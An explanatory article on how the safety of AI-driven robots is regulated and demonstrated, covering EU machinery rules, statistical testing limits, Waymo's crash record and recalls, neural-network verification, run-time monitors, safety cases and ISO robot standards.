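The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing an older directive, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation does not cover motor vehicles, so robotaxis fall under other rules. This summer the EU changed how it regulates AI in machines with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify its AI rules. This newer regulation came into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

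Under the amendment, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as the legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their machines comply.

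The new AI requirements could therefore arrive about 18 months after the rest of the regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause.

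The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this concern. If the braking system counts as self-evolving, it will have to record its safety-related decisions from January. But the regulation requires these records only so that manufacturers can show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies. It does not give the driver a right to see them.

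## Can tests or proofs show that a complex robot is safe?

Rare, serious failures need very long tests. If failures arrive at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test is the one that would have given such a test only a 5 per cent chance:

exp(−λn) = 0.05
λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, engineers need three million failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident that a robot's failure rate is below one per million hours. Running 100 robots day and night, they would need 3.4 years to accumulate those hours.

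A robot also has to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. If its true rate is one failure per million hours, it has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without a failure. A robot ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. A single failure raises the required testing to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years for the same 100 robots.

All of this assumes that the robots stay the same. If the developer releases new software every month, 100 robots collect about 73,000 hours with each version, enough to show a rate below one failure per 24,000 hours. Experience with earlier versions is still some evidence if an update changes little, but with a learned controller it is hard to know how much has changed.

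### Simulation and near misses

Simulated hours are cheap. If 1,000 simulated robots run at ten times real speed, they complete three million hours in less than two weeks. Developers can also make rare situations common. Suppose a wheelchair comes out of a side room in front of a hospital robot once in 10,000 trips. The developers simulate that moment 10,000 times with different speeds and angles, and the robot hits the wheelchair 20 times. The estimated collision rate is

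(20 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 5 million trips

The estimate depends on the accuracy of both factors. If wheelchairs come out ten times as often as assumed, collisions will be ten times as frequent. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the count of 20 is too low. A simulation also includes only the hazards that people added or that came from recorded data.

Near misses come from the real world and are much more common than accidents. If robots pass within five centimetres of somebody 1,000 times for every collision, a rate of one collision per million hours corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours, which a small fleet can measure in a few weeks. Estimating accident rates this way works only if the ratio stays the same. A robot that cannot detect glass doors will drive into one at full speed without any near misses first, because it never tries to avoid the glass.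 An update can also change the ratio, for instance by making the robot pass people more closely but brake more reliably.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Robotaxis have by far the largest public record of any robot that works among people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. All the companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles in California together drove a little over nine million test miles in a year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, 271 million miles would take about 30 years.

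The table compares crashes per million miles with those of average human drivers in the same cities.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but it had about three. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, its true rate is very probably below 0.035 per million miles, a sixth of the human rate.

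Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and it publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figures are less certain because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 per cent of injuries that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison may understate its advantage.

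The advantage also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's injury crashes were 96 per cent below the human benchmark at junctions, but only 48 per cent below it for rear-end collisions. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault, and a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

These results are strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on ordinary streets than human drivers would. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had its most serious recent problems.

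### What large-scale driving exposed

Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Yet several faults appeared only when thousands of cars were driving.

Waymo's software had a function for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble with school buses before an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a Waymo car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The update had not changed the function for making way, only the predictions it relied on.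 Sculley and colleagues had warned of this kind of side effect.

The police issued 12 citations for this behaviour in about seven weeks. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that the fleet was driving around two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile road test of the new version would have had an 8 per cent chance of producing a citation. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since the police don't catch every one. Staged tests with a school bus might have found the fault much sooner than ordinary driving, but only if somebody had repeated them after a change to the prediction software.

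Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. Waymo's engineers had found and removed a real cause, but evidently it wasn't the only one. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is looking into cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

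A similar sequence occurred in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April 2026, five on the same day, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

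In November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall, issued the same day, concerned hand signals at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same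 Day* (2026).

As Waymo has pointed out, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones, so the crash statistics did not reveal the problem. A car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting them counts as a success in those statistics. Regulators treated the incidents as near misses, which seems right, because the same behaviour could easily kill someone on another day.

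The incidents also came in clusters. Seven cars with the same software may make the same mistake at the same roadworks, which seven human drivers would rarely do. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, so a million miles driven by identical cars in the same few cities are weaker evidence than they seem about conditions the cars have not met. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo also recalled cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, a fault that no amount of driving on dry roads would have revealed. According to Waymo, the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights had likewise worked in smaller power cuts before they overloaded its staff in San Francisco.

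A low average injury rate doesn't show that a robot is safe in every situation. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. A fleet can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers and still drive less cautiously past a school than a careful parent would.

### What it means to verify a neural network

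A proof can cover situations that no test has tried. To verify a neural network f is to show that every input in a given set X leads to an output in a permitted set Y:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

The set X may contain infinitely many inputs. Take a tiny network that sets a robot's speed in metres a second from its distance d to an obstacle in metres:

speed = max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, d − 2)

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. If d is between 0 and 0.5, both neurons output zero, so the speed is zero. This proves that the robot stands still at every distance up to half a metre, including distances that are never tested.

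Larger networks need automatic methods, and the fast ones are imprecise. One fast method calculates the range of each neuron separately. For d between 0 and 3, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives a speed between −1 and 2.5. The true range is 0 to 1.5. The calculated range is too wide because the method treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on the same distance. As a result, it cannot prove that the robot never drives backwards. Such errors grow from layer to layer.

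An exact verification method treats each combination of neurons being on or off as a separate case. Two neurons give at most four cases, but 300 neurons could give 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs can rule out most of these cases without examining them one by one, but at worst the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The standard example of proving properties of neural networks is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built it from 45 small networks, each with about 300 neurons and 13,000 parameters. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. They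 proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Some of the proofs took many hours.

### Why robot policies are harder

A vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters is about half a million times as large as one ACAS Xu network, but defining the set X is a bigger obstacle than size. Engineers can write down X for ACAS Xu as five ranges of numbers, but for a robot with a camera they would want X to be "every image in which a person is in the way", and nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. They can define smaller sets, such as all versions of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1 per cent. A proof about that set is useful against camera noise, but it doesn't cover a photograph of a different person.

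*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply mathematical specification and proof to learned robot controllers. It concludes that the growing complexity that made these controllers useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them. Rewards and demonstrations, the usual ways of telling a controller what to do, are too imprecise to state a requirement that unfolds over time.

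Temporal logic can state such requirements exactly. In the survey's example, a robot in an office building must keep returning to two offices, O₁ and O₂, must never be in the conference room C while it is busy, and must visit the break room B at least once:

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "at some time from now on", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So □◇O₁ means that, at every moment, a visit to the first office still lies ahead.

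A model checker then explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings. It either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or produces one that does not. The number of possible situations grows quickly as facts are added to the description. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a hospital floor can combine in about a million ways, and 50 can combine in about 10¹⁵. To keep the number manageable, engineers leave facts out, so the proof applies only to the simplified hospital. Quartey, whose planner checks its steps in a similar way, likewise claims only that the robot's behaviour can be assessed "under the assumptions of their models".

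Falsification is a weaker alternative to proof, in which software searches for a situation that violates the requirement. Signal temporal logic helps by measuring the margin by which the robot meets the requirement. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its closest approach is 0.7 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres. The software can gradually change the scene to shrink the margin until it becomes negative, which means the robot has failed. This can work with a policy of any size because it only needs to run the policy. But Manganaris and colleagues stress that finding no violation doesn't guarantee that none exists. For large policies, falsification is therefore a better kind of testing but can't replace proof.

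Proof is more useful when engineers apply it to the smaller parts around a large network. They can verify the guard that limits the network's commands, as in the Simplex architecture, or the written code that decides which task comes next. Researchers have verified this kind of code for Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose behaviour follows high-level rules, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026).

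### Proofs and monitors for a debris-removal robot

Farrell and colleagues also describe using proof and checks during operation to verify a robot designed to clear debris from orbit. The robot is a spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper. It has to find a good place to grasp a piece of debris, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision. The software already existed when the researchers began to verify it.

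The researchers first modelled how the hardware and software fitted together, then wrote 20 requirements in restricted English, which a tool called FRET translates into temporal logic. The requirements covered, for example, whether the camera data produced a valid 3D picture of the target, whether the software chose the best grasping point, and whether the gripper touched the right place with the right force.

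The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify parts of the design before anything ran. Such a proof can show that a procedure for choosing the best of several grasping points always returns a valid one, but not that the camera has measured those points correctly. For that, they used run-time monitors, which checked the messages passing between the robot's programs against the requirements while the robot worked.

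The team then introduced faults on purpose, and the monitors detected them. This is an important check, though people usually inject the faults they can think of. Tests on a physical testbed showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. For instance, a simulated gripper can apply exactly the force the software commands, but a real one has friction, delay and a limited range. Neither the proofs nor the simulation could have revealed these limits, because both started from the same idealised description.

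The study covers only one grasp, but combining a proof with monitors suits a robot meant to run for years. The proof stays valid as long as the code does not change, and the monitors keep checking assumptions that may stop being true as the robot wears. Farrell and colleagues found that modular software made this approach much easier, since each requirement has to refer to something that passes between modules.

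### Have AI-written proofs lowered the cost?

Proving software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known verified program of its size. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its original verification in 2009 took about 20 person-years. Few robotics companies could have put that much work into a component they planned to change within a year.

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) reported that the models' success rate at completing proofs in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because Dafny checks the proof automatically, though the checking software is itself large and could contain errors. The greatest benefit for a robot with a long working life may be that a model can try to repair the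 proof overnight each time engineers change the guard's code.

The saving applies mostly to ordinary code, and only to one part of the work, because somebody still has to decide what to prove. A model could correctly prove that the robot always stops for people, with "people" defined as whatever the camera network labels as a person. The proof would pass the checker, but the robot could still run over somebody the network missed. Engineers therefore have to review the specification more carefully than the proof, and measure whether the brakes and sensors behave as the specification assumes. A better proof-writer also doesn't help with a requirement that nobody can express, such as a definition of all images that contain a wheelchair.

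### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Tests, proofs and monitors each support a different part of the claim that a robot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that connects them. It starts with the claim that the robot is safe for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. Engineers often draw it as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, as a team did for an underwater robot that inspects cables and pipes. Farrell and colleagues describe another project's safety case, for drones in underground mines. Mines have no GPS, and a drone may also lose its signal there, so the project team had to argue that a drone that lost its signal could retrace its path and land by itself without hitting anything or, in the worst case, causing a fire or an explosion.

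For a hospital robot, the main claim might be that it seriously injures somebody less than once in a million hours on two named floors. The developers could support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false later |
|---|---|---|
| The policy commands a dangerous movement at most once in 100 hours | The guard's log over 10,000 hours | A new policy or a busier ward |
| The guard fails to prevent the injury at most once in 10,000 such cases | Proof of the stopping distance; 30,000 staged trials without a failure | Worn brakes or a dirty scanner |
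| The policy and the guard do not fail for the same reason | Separate sensors; tests with glass, mirrors and dark clothing | A change that makes both depend on one sensor |

If all three claims hold, the rate of serious injuries is at most

(1 ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 per million hours

At one staged trial a minute, 30,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three weeks. With the 10,000 hours of logs, the total is 10,500 hours, less than half a per cent of the three million hours that a direct test would need. The argument relies on the third claim in place of most of that testing.

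The safety estimate depends heavily on that claim. Suppose that in 1 per cent of the dangerous cases the person is wearing very dark clothing, which neither the policy's sensors nor the guard's can detect. The guard then fails in at least one case in 100 rather than one in 10,000, and the robot injures somebody about once in 10,000 hours. The staged trials would not have revealed this if the dummy always wore a white coat. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time looking for causes that could make both the policy and the guard fail.

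A safety case can also go out of date while the robot is still operating. The last column of the table is in effect a list of things to monitor, and an alarm should identify the failed claim. Waymo also has a safety case, and describes its crash statistics as a check on it after the fact. Any part of such a case that assumed the cars would wait for school buses became false with the August 2025 release, several weeks before the engineers found out why.

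### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

Standards set out the claims developers have to support. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, fences and workpieces. The split matters because the same arm can be harmless with a soft gripper but lethal with a knife. The new edition incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share their workspace with people. It is also more explicit about how reliable each safety function must be, and it covers cybersecurity where an intruder could make the robot dangerous.

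Many of these safety functions, such as the emergency stop, have to reach Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and from how the circuit detects faults, instead of running three million hours of tests. This method works for simple parts with a long history. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a neural network that detects people, which is a strong reason to keep one out of the emergency stop.

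A robot without a fence can protect people by keeping its distance. The required distance covers how far the person and the robot can move towards each other before the robot has stopped. Take a person who walks at 1.6 metres a second and a robot that approaches at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With 0.1 metres for measurement errors,

distance = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres

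A run-time monitor can check this rule directly. Farrell and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor did this for a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse, using limits derived from the standards for collaborative robots.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover robots in hospitals or homes, and it fits humanoids badly even in factories. An industrial arm that loses power locks its brakes and stays where it is, but a humanoid falls over. ISO therefore began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The standard has to specify what such a robot should do instead of cutting its power, and how a manufacturer can demonstrate that it will do so reliably. Until a manufacturer can show that, the safest assumption is that the robot may fall in any direction. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall would then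 need about 1.7 metres of clearance in addition to the 1.2 metres given above, or 2.9 metres in all, which would leave no room for anyone to walk past in most hospital corridors.
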